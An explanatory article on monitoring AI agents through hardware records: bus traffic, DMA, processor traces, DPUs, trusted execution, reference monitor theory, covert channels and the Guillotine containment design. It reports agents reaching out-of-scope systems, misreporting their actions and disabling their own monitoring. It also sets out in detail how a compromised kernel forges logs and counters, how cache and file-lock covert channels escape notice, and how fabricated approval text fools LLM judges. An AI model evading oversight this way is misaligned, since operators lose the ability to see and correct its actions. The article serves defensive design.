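# Monitoring AI agents from the hardware: bus traffic, direct memory access and CPU instructions

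## How a program's actions reach the hardware, and where a monitor can sit

Hardware monitoring of AI agents means watching what an agent does to a computer through records from the machine's own chips and wires, instead of relying on the operating system's records. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a shell, files and a network connection, and its host is the server and operating system where its commands run. Operators normally monitor a host through software, using system logs, a sandbox around the agent, and hooks inside the kernel (the privileged core of the operating system). An agent that takes over the kernel can control all of these. Processors, memory controllers and network cards also record their own activity. Engineers use these records to tune performance, and security researchers have used them to look for malware. The proposal is to use them to monitor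 agents as well.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems outside the authorized scope of their tests (Raftari, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, 2026). Some of the agents misreported what they had done, according to NVIDIA (2026), which introduced a hardware monitoring platform in response. In October, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring, including one agent that had falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

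How much hardware monitoring can add depends on where in the machine a record is made and who controls it afterwards. Following one action down to the hardware shows why. Suppose an agent types a shell command on an ordinary Linux server with an Intel processor, and the command reads a file, report.txt, and sends it to another server over the internet.

### The system call

The shell starts a program, which cannot access the disk or the network card directly. It has to go through the kernel by making system calls, which use special instructions to switch the processor into the kernel's privileged mode. The upload needs one call to open the file, one or more to read it, and others to open a connection and send the data.

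The action is easier to read at the system call than anywhere else on the path. The kernel has the file's name, the process making the request, the server's address and the number of bytes. An audit log can store all of this, and a sandbox can act on it. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, uses a small broker process to act on it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the broker traps every socket call (a request to use the network) and forwards it to a supervisor, which checks it against a policy and opens the real connection.

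The administrator can read these records, but so can anyone who gains the administrator's powers. According to *ClawGuard* (2026), a proposal to monitor agents through their computers' radio emissions, an intruder with kernel privilege can forge logs, suppress events, modify programs and blind monitors that run inside the kernel. A compromised kernel can therefore falsify everything that software records at this step.

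### Counters and traces in the processor core

While the program and the kernel run, the processor core can keep two kinds of record of its own.

A performance counter is a register that counts one type of event, such as completed instructions or cache misses. Software selects the event, starts the counter and reads the total later. For the upload, the counters might show a burst of cache misses and a few million instructions, but no file name or address. *Perf events and tool security*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes who may read the totals. Processes running as root, the account with full privileges, face no restrictions. Others must pass permission checks, unless an administrator has granted them a specific privilege for performance monitoring. The kernel can also reprogram, stop or overwrite a counter, so a compromised kernel can report any total.

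An instruction trace contains far more. Intel's version, Intel Processor Trace, writes a stream of compressed packets describing the path a program took through its code. According to the manual page *perf-intel-pt(1)*, the packet for a conditional branch records only whether the program took the branch. To reconstruct the exact flow of execution, a decoder has to step through a copy of the executed code, instruction by instruction, and use the packets to determine which way the program went at each conditional branch. In the example, an analyst could follow the program through its file-reading routine, then its encryption library, then the routine that sends data, but the branch packets would not include the contents of report.txt.

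Decoding fails where the decoder has no accurate copy of the code. This happens with self-modifying programs and with language engines that generate machine code as they run, which is how most JavaScript runs. Tracing also produces hundreds of megabytes per second for each core, and if software cannot copy the data out quickly enough, the buffer fills and part of the trace is lost.

The processor writes the trace, but a kernel driver programs the control register that turns tracing on and selects what to include. The decoder also needs what the manual calls side-band information, such as which process was running at each moment and where its code was in memory, and on a normal system the kernel supplies it. A compromised kernel can therefore spoil the record in at least three ways. It can switch tracing off, overwrite the buffer before anything collects its contents, or leave the packets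 intact and falsify the side-band information.

### Page tables, caches and the memory controller

To serve the read call, the kernel has to find the file's contents. If another program read the file recently, a copy may already be in memory, and the disk does nothing. Otherwise the storage device delivers the data into memory. Either way, the kernel then copies the data into the program's buffer. The program will usually encrypt the data before sending it, so anyone further along the path who lacks the key sees the outgoing data only as ciphertext.

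The program refers to its buffer by a virtual address, which has meaning only within that program. The processor's memory management unit converts it into a physical address by looking it up in page tables, which map memory in blocks called pages, typically 4 kilobytes each. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes a hierarchy of up to five levels, each pointing to the next. Every page has permission bits, which govern what a program may do with it, and a dirty bit, which the hardware sets when something writes to the page. If a lookup fails or the permissions forbid the access, the processor raises a page fault and the kernel takes over.

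The dirty bit is a record of sorts. It shows that a page has changed since it was loaded, but not when, how often or by whose hand. The kernel builds the tables and can edit them, so it can also clear the bit. This matters a good deal for memory introspection, the technique of reading a running machine's memory from outside and reconstructing what its software is doing. An outside reader gets raw physical memory. To work out which page belongs to which process it needs the page tables and other kernel data, and a compromised kernel may have altered those. (Even with honest tables there remains a distance between low-level events and the meaning of an action, the so-called semantic gap.)

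Most of the program's reads and writes go no further than the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Only requests for data the caches do not hold, and data the caches have to push out, pass through the memory controller to the main memory chips. Counters at the memory controller add up this traffic, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, counters for memory controllers, interconnects and PCIe links do not attribute what they count to any process. They can therefore show that the machine moved a gigabyte, but not that the agent's shell moved it. The kernel controls these counters in the same way as those in the core.

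### The network card fetches the data

The kernel divides the data into network packets and hands them to the driver, the kernel code that operates the network card. The card then fetches the packets by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the processor copying the data.

DMA requires another kind of address. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux manual for driver writers by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, distinguishes the virtual address the driver uses, the physical address of the memory, and the bus address the device uses. The driver passes the virtual address to a mapping function, which returns a bus address. The driver then puts the bus address in a descriptor, a short entry in a queue that the driver and card share. The descriptor is in effect an instruction to send a given number of bytes from that address.

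The rest is an exchange over PCI Express (PCIe), the links that connect cards to the processor. Neugebauer, Antichi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding PCIe performance for end host networking*, model a simple card, for which one outgoing packet takes these steps:

1. The driver writes 4 bytes to the card, moving the pointer that marks the end of the queue.
2. The card reads the 16-byte descriptor from the host's memory.
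3. The card reads the packet itself, from the address in the descriptor.
4. After transmission, the card writes 4 bytes to raise an interrupt.
5. The driver reads 4 bytes from the card to find out which descriptors it has finished.

Each of these is a bus transaction and travels as one or more small PCIe packets, with headers giving the type and length. A memory read takes a request in one direction and one or more completions carrying the data in the other. With common settings, a card may ask for at most 512 bytes per request and receive at most 256 bytes per completion. Reading a full-sized 1,500-byte network packet from memory then takes three requests and six completions, and the completions' headers add 120 bytes. An analyzer on the link could capture all nine PCIe packets, including the data.

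The pattern is less regular on real machines. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that one Intel card fetches up to 40 descriptors at a time, and that a widely used fast driver turns interrupts off. A monitor built to detect the five steps in order, once per packet, would not work on such machines, so its designers need to know which card and driver the machine uses.

### The IOMMU check

The IOMMU sits between the card and memory. It translates device addresses and blocks any access that the device has no permission to make. An anonymous technical draft, *Optimizing Dataplane OS through Intra-host Network Analysis*, traces a request through it on an Intel server. The request arrives at the port where the PCIe link enters the processor and waits in a queue. The IOMMU looks for the address in a small cache of recent translations and, if it isn't there, looks it up in its own page tables in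 main memory. The request goes on to the processor's cache or to memory only after its address has been translated. Because translation happens on the processor's side, someone tapping the PCIe link sees untranslated addresses and would need the IOMMU's tables to work out which memory they refer to.

Hardware counters record how often the translation cache hits or misses. Some platforms also report violations, such as a device trying to write through a read-only mapping, and Miller and colleagues note that these reports go to the kernel's log. The kernel again controls the evidence, and its mapping functions also decide what each device may reach. The IOMMU can therefore protect a sound kernel against a faulty or malicious device. But where the kernel sets the IOMMU's tables, it gives no protection against a malicious kernel, which can map any memory it controls and then delete the violation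 reports.

### Traffic that never reaches main memory

A tap on the wires to the memory chips may miss the upload entirely at this point, because the card can read the data from the processor's cache instead. Since the Xeon E5 family, Intel's server processors have let devices exchange data directly with the last-level cache, which Intel describes as the primary source and destination of device data, in place of main memory. According to *Reexamining Direct Cache Access* (Farshin, Roozbeh and colleagues, 2020), a card reading memory gets the data from the cache if it is there, and from main memory only if it isn't. A packet that the program wrote a moment ago is very likely still in the cache.

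Switching the feature off might not help. According to *Optimizing Dataplane OS through Intra-host Network Analysis*, the switch affects only what devices write to memory, and their reads still come from the cache. In the paper's experiments, turning the feature off sharply increased memory traffic on the machine that was receiving and forwarding packets, but did not change it on the machine that was sending them. The paper is an unsigned draft, which is weak evidence for a general rule. If the result holds, a memory-bus monitor could see incoming data with the feature off but still miss outgoing data, such as a file that an agent copies to a stranger's server.

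Intel added counters for this traffic, and Farshin and colleagues describe a tool that uses them to show how many PCIe reads and writes hit or missed the cache. The counters give only totals, and the tool runs on the host.

### The network card and the DPU

An ordinary network card counts the packets it sends and reports the count through its driver, so a compromised kernel can alter the number before anyone sees it. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. It can log the destination, size and time of each packet and drop those that break a rule, with no help from the host. Engineers adopted DPUs largely for efficiency. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes DPUs taking over telemetry collection because constantly polling processor registers interrupts the host's work. In this design, the DPU sends the results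 out over a dedicated PCIe path. Separating the DPU from the host also helps security, because a compromised host kernel cannot rewrite what the DPU has stored as long as the host has no administrative access to it.

Moving the monitor off the host protects its record, but a compromised kernel can still influence what it observes. If the DPU collects counter readings from the host's software, those readings are only as trustworthy as the host. Packet records are more reliable because the DPU itself handles every packet sent through the card. The kernel can still split a file into small pieces, send it slowly, or make the traffic resemble something innocent. *ClawGuard* acknowledges a similar weakness in radio monitoring, where an intruder with root access may change processor settings or shape the workload to make different activities harder to tell apart.

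### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment limits the kernel's control over the machine. It is a region whose memory and processor state the hardware protects from everything else, including the host's operating system. In Arm's version, which Abdollahi and colleagues describe, the region is a whole virtual machine, and a small piece of trusted firmware manages its page tables. The host still allocates memory and schedules processor time, so it can delay the virtual machine or deny it resources, but it cannot read or change what is inside.

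An agent that has taken control of the host's kernel cannot edit the private memory of a monitor running inside the region. But if the agent runs inside the region, the hardware also prevents a monitor on the host from inspecting the agent's memory.

A protected monitor is useful only if people elsewhere can check that it is the right one. They can do this through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software and settings it started with. In Arm's scheme, the firmware computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the virtual machine's initial state, such as its kernel and startup options. It puts the hash in a token with a challenge value that shows the token is new, and a verifier compares the hash with the expected one. Running software can add further measurements later. A DPU needs something comparable, because a separate computer running altered firmware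 is no more trustworthy than the host.

Abdollahi and colleagues state that attestation does not prove that the measured software remains uncompromised. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the monitor an hour after startup, the startup hash stays the same. So the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, includes the monitor's code as well as the hardware and firmware beneath it.

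### Six positions for a monitor

A monitor can sit at six broad positions along this path. The example left out the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Cloud servers commonly have one beneath the operating system the agent uses.

| Position | What is visible there | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the operating system | System calls, with file names, server addresses and processes | A kernel that the agent has not compromised |
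| Hypervisor | The virtual machine's memory, processor state and virtual devices | A hypervisor the agent cannot break into; reliable knowledge of the kernel's data structures; no hardware protection that hides the memory |
| Processor core | Event counts and the branches a program took | Control of the registers and buffers, which the kernel normally has; for traces, a copy of the code |
| On-chip interconnect | Traffic among caches, memory controller and PCIe ports, mostly as totals with no process attached | Privileged software that sets up the counters, or purpose-built circuitry with its own way out |
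| PCIe card, including a DPU | Network traffic through the card; host memory, if the card reads it by DMA | The card's firmware and separate administration; for memory reads, the IOMMU's permissions and the state of the caches |
| Physical bus tap | On the memory bus, accesses that miss the caches; on a PCIe link, device traffic with bus addresses | Physical security of the tap; unencrypted signals; knowledge of the address mappings |

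Positions lower in the table tend to depend less on the host's software, but their data is also harder for a person to recognize as an action such as "the agent uploaded report.txt". A PCIe card that serves as the network card can monitor the traffic passing through it without the host's help, but it needs permission from the IOMMU to read host memory. If the host's kernel sets those permissions, the system being monitored controls what the card can inspect. Having a hypervisor control the IOMMU's tables removes that dependence, but adds the hypervisor to the trusted computing base.

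A monitor's location also determines which actions it can record. If the agent had deleted report.txt from a local disk instead of uploading it, no data would have passed through the network card, so a DPU there would not have logged the deletion.

*ClawGuard*'s receiver fits the table only loosely. It picks up electromagnetic emissions from outside the machine and compares them with the workflow the agent was supposed to follow. It does not touch the bus or the software, so it is about as independent of the host as a monitor can be, though someone with physical access could jam the signal or tamper with the sensor.

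### Recording, detecting and blocking

People often use "monitoring" for three jobs that put different demands on the hardware. Recording means keeping an accurate account of events, detecting means deciding from that account that something is wrong, and blocking means preventing an event from taking effect.

A component can record, detect or block without doing the other two. A performance counter records events but doesn't classify them as acceptable or suspicious. The IOMMU blocks a forbidden access by checking a table, without analyzing what the device was doing. A classifier that reads last night's counter values and flags an unusual hour detects something, but too late to stop the agent from uploading report.txt during that hour.

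Blocking and detection differ most in how quickly they must work. Neugebauer and colleagues calculate that a network card on a 40-gigabit link full of 128-byte packets must handle a new packet about every 30 nanoseconds. Farshin and colleagues put the interval at 6.72 nanoseconds for the smallest packets at 100 gigabits per second, while one access to main memory takes around 100 nanoseconds. A device that blocks at those speeds has to apply simple rules, such as a list of permitted destinations, and run many checks in parallel. Detection can take longer. According to *perf-intel-pt(1)*, decoding an Intel instruction trace may take two or three orders of magnitude longer than collecting it, so one second of activity could need between 100 and 1,000 seconds of analysis, which is acceptable in an investigation but too slow to stop an upload.

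A detector's output can feed a blocker. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends letting signals such as anomaly scores tighten an agent's permissions but never extend them. Under this rule, fooling the detector into raising no alarm gives the agent no permissions beyond those it already had.

### The agent's host and the model's accelerators

Everything described so far happens on the machine where the agent's commands run. The model that chose the commands runs on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which may be in another building and belong to another company. The model's text output crosses a network, and software on the agent's side turns it into a shell command. NVIDIA's map of an agent system likewise puts the runtime that isolates an agent and records its actions in a different layer from the infrastructure that serves the model.

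GPU telemetry therefore measures the GPU's own activity and condition. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports an experiment that collected 20 values ten times a second from an NVIDIA L40S, including temperature, power draw, clock frequencies, memory errors and PCIe throughput. A sudden change in power might reveal an unusual workload, but none of these values could show that a shell on another server had opened report.txt. The experimenters also read the values through software on the GPU's host, with ordinary user privileges, so this hardware telemetry still passed through an operating system. Attribution was difficult here too. When other users' jobs shared the GPU, recordings that were supposed to be idle showed it 99% busy.

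Researchers who monitor accelerators mostly study governance questions, such as whether someone is secretly training a large model. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signs of real computation in timing and memory behavior, because current GPUs expose little telemetry that an outsider can trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes hardware mechanisms that would attest to who is running what, where and how much, for regulators or parties to a treaty. Such a mechanism could correctly attest that an approved model is running on an approved machine while that model's agent sends out a file it should not have accessed.

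## What hardware events can and cannot reveal in principle

Better equipment could remove some of the obstacles described so far, such as a trace buffer that fills too quickly or a counter that the kernel can reset. Other limits would remain even with a perfect recording of every hardware event. Security researchers worked out most of the theory behind these limits decades before AI agents had shell access.

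### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered shared computers on which any user might be hostile and could write and run any program. An operator who lets an agent run code faces much the same problem. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It looks up each attempt in a table of subjects (users and programs) and objects (such as files and devices), whose cells list the permitted operations. The report set three requirements:

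- Every access goes through the check. If some programs can skip it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The mechanism is small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The whole operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely and testers had already broken into it several times.

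Modern hardware gives similarly mixed results. The IOMMU comes close to a reference monitor for DMA. It checks each request that passes through it, with devices as the subjects and pages of memory as the objects. But if the host's kernel writes the IOMMU's tables, the IOMMU is not tamper-proof against that kernel. A DPU can check every packet it carries, but it runs a complete operating system, so it would have difficulty meeting the size requirement. Performance counters check nothing, so they could only supply evidence to another mechanism.

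Anderson also assumed that the hardware worked properly and judged that hardware faults rarely affected security. That assumption matters much more when the monitor is itself hardware.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and end the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most hardware enforcement work this way, and a step can be as small as one memory access. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

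Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite step and can't be undone. "The agent never sends a packet to an address off the approved list" is a safety property, because the first such packet permanently violates it.

"Every program eventually gets access to the disk" is not a safety property, because no step marks its violation. However long a program has waited, it might still get access. Setting a limit of ten seconds turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it by stopping programs, because time keeps passing after they stop. A monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

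A monitor also cannot tell whether an agent has broken a rule about information flow, because that depends on what the agent would have done in other possible runs, and the monitor sees only one. Suppose nothing in the customer records may influence what the agent sends, and the agent sends the number 7. This reveals something about the records only if the agent would have sent a different number had the records been different. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which prevents leaks as a side effect.

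One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending anything after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and after that stops the program if it tries to send anything. A circuit could do this easily. But the rule would also stop an agent that had read a file from uploading a harmless log. It also works only if the monitor detects every read and every send. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them hidden deep in the system. Reads can be just as hard to detect. A monitor on the storage link would miss the read of a file already in memory, so it would stay in its first state and let the upload through.

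The monitor also needs enough control to stop the program. A passive bus tap can only observe, so it can enforce a policy only if it sends its output to a device that can intervene, such as a switch that cuts the network connection.

Designers of agent monitors still use this theory. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces rules on the skills that agents load, describes itself as a reference monitor in the tradition of Schneider. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends the result to agents whose actions cannot be undone. Ray considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives, but not if it must allow or refuse each payment immediately. By the same reasoning, a DPU that can store packets temporarily could enforce some rules that a simple packet filter could not, provided the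 other end of the connection tolerates the delay.

### The semantic gap

People write policies about files, users and purposes, while hardware events consist of addresses, register values and interrupts. This semantic gap was a central problem in Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). They used the term "virtual machine introspection" for inspecting a virtual machine from outside to analyze the software running in it.

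Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted an intrusion detector that had a good view of the host's software and was also protected from intruders. A detector on the host has a good view, but an intruder who takes over the host can stop it from detecting the attack or make it report false data. A detector on the network is better protected but can examine only traffic. Moving the detector beneath the virtual machine isolates it from the intruder, gives it access to all the machine's memory, registers and devices, and lets it intercept some operations. It also keeps the trusted software fairly small, with Garfinkel and Rosenblum citing hypervisors of around 30,000 lines of code.

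The detector still has to interpret raw memory using kernel data, such as the list of running processes, which an intruder may have altered. Some checks still work if the data has been altered, such as scanning all of memory for a known byte pattern or protecting a sensitive region against writes. Many later tools relied on more than these checks. Jain, Baig and colleagues, in *SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap* (2014), found that much of the progress in closing the semantic gap between raw memory and its meaning had come from trusting the guest operating system again, although introspection was supposed to work without that trust.

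AI agents add a second gap, between an agent's actions and the task behind them. According to *AgentSight* (2025), tools that record system calls show what an agent did but cannot distinguish a benign task from a malicious one, while tools that trace the agent's application miss what happens outside its process. So even after a hardware monitor has identified that a program opened a file and sent it somewhere, it cannot show what task this was for.

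An analyst who knows enough about the operating system can often close the first gap, because the process list is in memory. The problem is harder when the recorded events do not contain the answer.

### When two actions produce the same events

Let *t* be one execution, including everything that matters to the policy, such as which file the agent sent. Let *h*(*t*) be the hardware events that the monitor collects from it, and let *P* be the set of allowed executions. Some rule can classify every execution correctly from its events exactly when, for all executions *t* and *t′*:

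*h*(*t*) = *h*(*t′*) implies that *t* and *t′* are both in *P* or both outside it.

If an allowed and a forbidden execution produce the same events, a rule that sees only those events must give the same answer for both, and so is wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, each possible set of events comes only from allowed executions or only from forbidden ones, so a rule can classify every execution correctly. Tripakis and Rudie, in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021), give the general version of this result for several observers who pool their records. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) likewise assumes in its theory of AI safeguards that they can base decisions only on what they observe.

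To block forbidden runs, a monitor must be able to distinguish them from allowed runs using only the events that occur while stopping the run would still help.

Suppose an agent may upload encrypted build logs to a server but must not upload customer records. It uses the same program to send 2 MiB of encrypted logs in one run and 2 MiB of encrypted customer records in another. If the network card fetches the data from memory in PCIe packets that each carry 256 bytes, both runs produce 2,097,152 ÷ 256 = 8,192 packets. A monitor that collects only packet counts and sizes gets identical measurements from both runs, so it has to allow both uploads or forbid both.

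Capturing the contents of the packets would make the two records differ, so the formal condition could then hold. But the condition only requires the records to contain the information, even if no one can extract it. A monitor without the key has no feasible way to tell which ciphertext came from which file, so capturing the contents would not help much in practice.

Other hardware events might distinguish an upload of customer records from an upload of logs. If the agent takes the records straight from a database, an instruction trace could show the program running database code that a log upload never uses (though traces of interpreted programs are harder to read). But if the agent had exported the records to an ordinary file an hour earlier, it could upload them the same way as the logs. The monitor would then also need a record of the export and a way to connect it to the upload.

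### What added context would settle

The obvious remedy is to add facts about the upload to the packet record. Each one helps under some conditions only:

| Added fact | When it separates the two uploads | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Different programs handle logs and records | The agent's shell sends both |
| File | The file's name matches its contents | The agent has copied the records into build.log |
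| Destination | The records go to a server that never receives logs | Both go to the same storage service |
| Origin of the data | A label has followed the data since the agent read it | The label was lost or falsified on the way |

*AgentLoupe* (2026) attempts something like the last row of the table. It captures an agent's exchange with its model, creates a label in the kernel, and propagates the label to the resources the agent touches. An investigator could then trace an upload back to the prompt that led to it. But an agent that has compromised the kernel can falsify the label, the process and the file name. The destination is the only fact in the table that a DPU can get without the host's help.

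Accepting some errors does not remove the limit. Suppose the monitor blocks a fraction *q* of all uploads that produce this record of 8,192 packets. It then blocks a fraction *q* of the legitimate log uploads and misses a fraction 1 − *q* of the thefts. To miss no more than 5% of the thefts, it has to block at least 95% of the legitimate uploads. Ray gives the general result for a single decision. With given information, each miss rate has a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of rules can beat. Extra information can lower that minimum but never raises it.

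His experiments with language models as judges show how much can depend on knowing where an instruction came from. He took 123 tool calls and made two versions of each, with identical actions and instructions. In one version the instruction came from the trusted user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output. Because the actions were identical, a judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. When the judges were also told the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized version as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs, while a 3-billion model did so in 56% and a half-billion model in 50%.

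False context can also mislead a monitor. In a separate test, Ray added 16 tokens to malicious instructions to suggest that an administrator had approved them. The share of malicious instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. These judges read text, not bus traffic, but false process and file names from the host could similarly mislead a hardware monitor that relies on them.

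Combining monitors can reveal violations that none of them could detect alone. In an example from Tripakis and Rudie, two events *a* and *b* should always alternate, but a bad run ends with extra *b*'s. For an AI agent, *a* could be an approval in a software log and *b* an upload that a DPU records. If two uploads follow one approval, the log's single approval is consistent with a proper run of one approval and one upload, and the DPU's two uploads are consistent with a proper run of two of each. Comparing the two counts exposes the extra upload.

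Designers cannot always establish in advance that a set of monitors is sufficient. Tripakis and Rudie report that no algorithm can decide this for every system and policy, even when both are described by simple finite-state machines. It is possible to check a stricter condition, that at least one monitor can always tell by itself whether the policy has been violated, but the time their method takes grows exponentially with the number of monitors.

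### What hardware events reveal that software logs miss

Software logs can also fail to distinguish one run from another, and hardware events can fill some of these gaps. Suppose the agent compromises the kernel, uploads the 2 MiB of customer records and removes every trace of the upload from the logs. The logs now match those of a run in which the agent sent nothing, but the DPU's record still includes the outgoing traffic. If the logs account for 40 MiB of traffic and the DPU counted 42 MiB, the difference is evidence of a hidden transfer, although the packets cannot show what it contained.

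This comparison assumes that the agent cannot alter the DPU's record and that the operator has allowed for legitimate differences, such as packet headers and retransmissions. The agent could also hide the records inside an upload that the logs do report. A monitor that compares totals would not detect this.

When a device writes to memory by DMA, neither a system call log nor an instruction trace records the write itself, although the trace might show the driver setting it up. Garfinkel and Rosenblum list direct writes from devices among the ways a program with enough privilege can modify a running Linux kernel. On the PCIe link, the write appears as a transaction with an address and data. To recognize it as an attack on the kernel, an analyst has to translate the address and know what belongs there.

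Programs can also affect one another through shared hardware. Two programs on different cores of a processor often share its last-level cache. One can signal a 1 by repeatedly filling part of that cache and a 0 by leaving it alone. The other detects the signal by timing its own memory reads, which become slower when its data has been pushed out of the cache. An ordinary audit log would not record this exchange because it involves no file, socket or message handled by the operating system. Cache-miss counts would rise and fall with the signal, but they would also rise when a program was just processing a large amount of data. A high count therefore shows that programs are competing for the cache, but not that they are communicating.

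### The confinement problem

Signals through a shared cache are one case of the confinement problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A company that gives an agent access to its files similarly wants to be sure that the agent cannot pass their contents to outsiders.

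Some of the leaks Lampson describes are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others use legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service, whose amount can encode a few bits. He reserved the term "covert channels" for means never intended to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between computing and using the disk, and a second program can detect the pattern from changes in the system's speed. Noise slows this down but does not prevent it, because a suitable code can get the message through reliably as long as the first program has any effect on the speed that the second observes.

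His most instructive example uses file locks. Suppose the system refuses to open a file that another program already has open. The sender opens a file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files serve as clocks, one to signal that a bit is ready and one to confirm that the receiver has read it. The contents of the files never change, so a monitor that inspected every byte written to disk would not detect the message.

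Blocking file locks would close this channel but leave the others open. To show that a program cannot leak, a designer would have to list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. The formal test for monitors has the same weakness. It compares only the executions in the designer's model of the system, which omits any channel nobody has thought of. A real system whose model passes the test may therefore still have other channels.

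Fixing the software's bugs does not solve this either. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), such channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. A rule against leaks can even create a channel, as Saltzer pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). The rule he examined gives each new object the secrecy level of the most secret thing its creator has read, so that programs with lower clearance cannot read it. If those programs can still detect that the object exists, the creator can send a 10-bit message by choosing how many objects to make, from none to 1,023. A hardware monitor that cuts a connection when an agent breaks a rule could open a similar channel. If outsiders can tell when the connection is cut, the agent can signal to them by choosing when to break the rule.

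Complete isolation would confine a program, but it would forbid even calls to the operating system, which Lampson considered impractical. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting how fast the covert channels can carry information. This protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, the 2 MiB of customer records would take about 194 days to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes.

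## Designs made for containing AI: Guillotine, Airlock and a memory-bus kill switch

Lampson's leaking program served its human owner, and most later research on hardware monitoring also assumes a human attacker, such as a malware author. A few designers have instead treated the AI as the attacker. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposed a "processor watchdog", separate hardware on the data bus that would freeze the processor for a millisecond and search its cache and memory for programs that an AI had modified.

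Three later designs are more detailed. An agent's model often runs on a different computer from its commands, so the designs apply to different machines. Guillotine would confine the machine that runs the model, and Airlock confines the machine that runs the agent's commands. A kill switch designed at Princeton University would sit inside the GPU and disable or slow it on command.

### Guillotine: separate cores for the model and its monitor

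The workshop paper *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a hypervisor for models that might cause a catastrophe. The attacker is a deployed model, which may escape from its sandbox by accident or on purpose. The design takes into account that the model might study the sandbox to find a way out, or rewrite itself to become more intelligent. The model might also manipulate technicians and administrators.

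An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the virtual machine it controls. Privilege modes stop the virtual machine from reading the hypervisor's memory directly, but the two still share caches and other internal structures that can leak information about the hypervisor. Guillotine runs the hypervisor and the AI model on separate cores. The hypervisor cores have their own caches and memory, and no wires connect the model cores to that memory. The hypervisor cores have private control buses to the model cores and a private bus to the model's memory.

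A hypervisor core can monitor what the model does with a block of data by setting a watchpoint on the block's address, which triggers when the model's code touches it. The hypervisor core can then halt the model core, read or change its registers and memory, advance it one instruction at a time, and let it resume or cut its power. It can also wipe the model core's internal structures, in case the model has hidden information there.

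This view is closer than any bus tap provides, and the model cannot falsify it by taking over a kernel. But the semantic gap might be wider than usual. Guillotine lets the model organize the software on its cores in any way, so a monitor could not rely on finding familiar data structures, such as Linux's list of processes.

The hypervisor cores also set the model cores' memory management units so that the model cannot add executable code or change existing code. Mickens and colleagues include this lock to stop a model from rewriting itself. It suits a program that performs the same kind of calculation for every request, but not a machine where an agent compiles and runs new programs. An agent's shell would probably have to run on another machine, and Guillotine could then record the commands sent and the results returned, but not what the commands did there. The lock also does not stop an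 interpreter, such as Python's, from running new scripts, because it reads them as data and needs no new executable pages.

All input and output goes through ports, each of which gives the model access to one device. A request takes three steps:

1. The model core writes the request into a region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor cores, and raises an interrupt.
2. A hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself.
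3. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

The model cores have no direct connection to the devices, so every access must go through the check, as Anderson requires. Guillotine also forbids the usual shortcut in fast cloud servers of letting a virtual machine operate part of a network card directly. It limits the rate of interrupts so that the model can't overwhelm a hypervisor core with requests.

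Guillotine also treats GPUs as devices, although they do most of the calculation for large models. The private buses reach the model cores and their memory, but many of a large model's intermediate values are in the GPU's memory. The hypervisor cores could presumably read those values, since they operate the GPU on the model's behalf. However, all traffic between the model's processor and its GPU would then pass through the hypervisor cores, and Mickens and colleagues do not estimate how much this would slow the model down.

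### Who decides that the model is misbehaving

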